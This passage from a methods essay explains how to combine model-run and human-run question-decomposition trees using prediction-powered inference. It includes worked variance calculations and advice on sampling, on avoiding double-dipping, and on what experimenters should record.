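Splitting helped in every row, but it raised people's scores by about 33 points and GPT-4's by 3 to 6. An experiment with GPT-4 alone would have shown that splitting helps but missed most of the benefit to people. The comparison is imperfect because people worked on 30 problems that GPT-4's first program had failed, while GPT-4 worked on larger sets that included some it had already solved.

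To find out which split helps people, the experimenter has to watch them do the work rather than ask them. When Wen and colleagues had people guess which of two splits would be more useful for repairs, the guesses were right 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-3.5 reached 62.5% after seeing examples of earlier repairs.

Replacing models with people in one job at a time can also hide how jobs affect each other. Suppose putting people at the leaves lowers a tree's accuracy by 2 points, because the models above them catch most of their mistakes, and putting people at the upper nodes lowers it by 3. A tree run entirely by people might be 15 points worse, because nobody catches the mistakes made at the leaves. Running some trees entirely with people helps to reveal this, as does putting a model at one kind of node in a human-run tree.

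### Running whole questions both ways

The third design runs a model tree on every question and a human tree on a small random sample of them. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for combining the two sets of results that doesn't require the model to be accurate.

The estimate of human accuracy is the model's average over all the questions, plus the average human-minus-model difference on the shared ones. The second part corrects the first. With N questions for the model and n shared questions, the variance of the estimate is

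σ²(difference) / n + σ²(model) / N,

where σ²(difference) is the variance of the human-minus-model difference from question to question, and σ²(model) is the variance of the model's results. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 times the square root of this variance on each side of the estimate.

Suppose a model tree answers 2,000 questions and gets 80% right, and people run 100 of them, chosen at random:

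| | Model tree right | Model tree wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human tree right | 67 | 1 |
| Human tree wrong | 13 | 19 |

The two trees are both right or both wrong on 86 questions. The human tree scores 12 points lower, so its estimated accuracy over all 2,000 questions is 80 − 12 = 68%.

The difference is −1 on 13 questions, +1 on one and 0 on the rest. The average of its square is 0.14 and its mean is −0.12, so its variance is 0.14 − 0.12² = 0.1256. The variance of the model's results is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The margin is therefore

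1.96 × √(0.1256 / 100 + 0.16 / 2,000) ≈ 0.072,

or about 7 points either way. The 100 human runs alone would also give 68%, but with a margin of about 9 points. Adding the model runs makes the estimate as precise as one from about 163 human runs.

The combined estimate improves on the human runs alone because it accounts for whether the shared questions were unusually easy or hard. If the model had scored 84% on those 100 questions and people 72%, the human runs alone would give an estimate of 72%. The correction would still be −12 points, so applying it to the model's 80% on the full set would still give 68%.

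The shared runs also show that the model tree overstates human accuracy by 12 points, give or take 7, so its accuracy is a poor prediction of how often people would be right. Because the small human sample limits precision, running the model on 20,000 questions would only make the estimate as precise as one from about 172 human runs.

### When the model runs add nothing

The method depends on the model and people succeeding on the same questions. In the example, if the model's successes had nothing to do with people's, the two would still agree on about 61% of the questions by chance. This table keeps the scores at 80% and 68% and changes only the agreement:

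| Agreement | Human runs alone | Corrected estimate | Corrected estimate, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | ±9.1 points | ±7.2 | ±6.9 |
| 80% | ±9.1 | ±8.6 | ±7.9 |
| 70% | ±9.1 | ±10.6 | ±8.9 |
| 62% | ±9.1 | ±12.0 | ±9.1 |

Below about 78%, the original method is worse than ignoring the model. The tuned version multiplies the model's results by a weight, λ, where 1 gives the original method and 0 ignores the model. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, and that a suitable weight keeps its variance no higher than that of the human data alone. But the experimenter has to estimate the weight from the same small sample, so the guarantee may not hold exactly. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), the tuned method helped only marginally on data where the model's preferences were weakly related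 to people's.

Adding model predictions to human data has brought only small gains in published studies of human behaviour. Hullman and colleagues describe one study in which adding 100,000 model predictions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas was worth at most 1,275 extra human decisions. In another, on social surveys, the gain was at most 14%. They expect larger gains for labelling text, where people disagree less.

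They also ask whether a researcher who has collected enough human data to measure the model's bias would do just as well with the human data alone. For trees, the answer depends on how long a human run takes. By the formula above, a margin of 5 points would require about 335 human trees without the model and about 220 with it. If each tree takes people three and a quarter hours, the model runs would save about 370 hours. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for planning the sample size.

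A correction for one tree design doesn't carry over to another. Suppose people score 12 points below the model when working in a tree but 20 points below it when one worker answers alone. The model runs would understate the tree's benefit to people by 8 points. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which labels that were 90% accurate still produced badly biased estimates, with 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only about 40% of the time. This can happen when a model's errors are related to the variable the researcher is studying. To compare two designs, the experimenter needs human runs of both.

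### Choosing and protecting the human sample

The questions that humans run must be a fair sample of all the questions. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) sets out three assumptions: the questions run by both humans and the model come from the same population as the rest, the model was trained on separate data, and the information the model needs is available for every question.

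If the experimenter picks questions that look manageable for people, the correction will be wrong for the hard ones. The experimenter can sample hard questions more often, as long as they know each question's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly.

Unfinished trees, which were common in Ought's Mosaic sessions, cause the same problem by accident, because they are probably harder. Dropping them would make people look better than they are, and Song and colleagues show that no version of the method removes this kind of bias, even one that uses human data alone. One solution is to define success as a right answer within the time limit, so that an unfinished tree counts as a failure.

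The second assumption rules out using the shared runs to improve the model. If an experimenter adjusts the prompts until the model matches people on those 100 questions, the correction measured there will be smaller than the one needed on other questions. Song and colleagues call this double-dipping and found that it made confidence intervals too narrow. The human runs used to adjust prompts should be separate from those used to measure the correction.

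The basic formula also assumes that the human runs are independent. If the same ten people run all 100 trees, one person's bad habit can affect many results, and the true margin will be wider than the calculated one. If they secretly ask a model for help, the correction will probably shrink.

Experimenters may also want to stop human checking once the margin of error is narrow enough. Ordinary confidence intervals lose their coverage guarantee if the researcher decides when to stop by repeatedly looking at the results. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes intervals that remain valid even then, and uses the model's judgments to choose which items people should check.

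### Targets that nobody can sample

These methods correct a model's results towards those of the people in the sample. Nobody can run HCH or a future model, so the human-minus-model difference can't be measured for either. A hundred runs with trained workers can show how far today's model is from those workers, but applying that result to HCH still takes an argument, which a larger sample doesn't strengthen.

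Weighting can help when the sample is unbalanced but still includes the target group. If the target is skilled workers and a fifth of the sample is skilled, the experimenter can give those workers' runs more weight, though this widens the margin of error. Weighting can't help if the sample has no skilled workers.

An experimenter could also run human trees with one, two and three levels to see whether the correction grows with depth. The results would be useful evidence about deeper trees, but the sampling guarantee covers only the depths that people ran. If the corrections at the first three levels were −4, −8 and −12 points, a linear trend would give −24 at the sixth, but errors could just as well level off or multiply.

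Small samples can also miss rare failures. If human-run trees fail disastrously on 1% of questions, 100 runs have a 37% chance of containing no such failure.

### What to record

Calderon and colleagues recommend that researchers describe the annotators and their training, report how well they agreed with one another, and justify the choice of ε. A model-run tree has more parts, so others need more information to check it:

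| What to record | What others can check with it |
|---|---|
| Whom or what the model stands for | Whether the human sample came from that target |
| The exact model version, settings, prompts and dates | Whether a rerun uses the same worker |
| Every context and action, including replies that the program rejected | Whether people act the same way in those contexts, and whether filters shaped the result |
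| The model's score without the tree, and without the source text | Whether the model already knew the answers |
| How the experimenter chose the questions, and which ones people ran | Whether the human sample was random |
| The workers' skills, training, pay, time limits and access to AI tools | Which people the result applies to |
| The number of unfinished human trees, and how they were scored | Whether hard questions dropped out |
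| How often two human teams got the same result on a question | How much agreement a model could reach at best |
| Both results for every shared question | The correction, its margin and the rate of agreement |
| The allowance or weight, the sample size, and when the experimenter fixed them | Whether the choices came after the results |

Results for each shared question are especially useful because averages alone don't show whether the model tree succeeds on the same questions as people. With average scores of 80% and 68%, the two could agree, meaning both are right or both are wrong, on anywhere from 48% to 88% of the questions.

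Later models may train on published human traces. One of the datasets that Calderon and colleagues used is available only on request, which they hoped would lower this risk. An experimenter could also share part of the human runs only on request and keep them for testing the next model.
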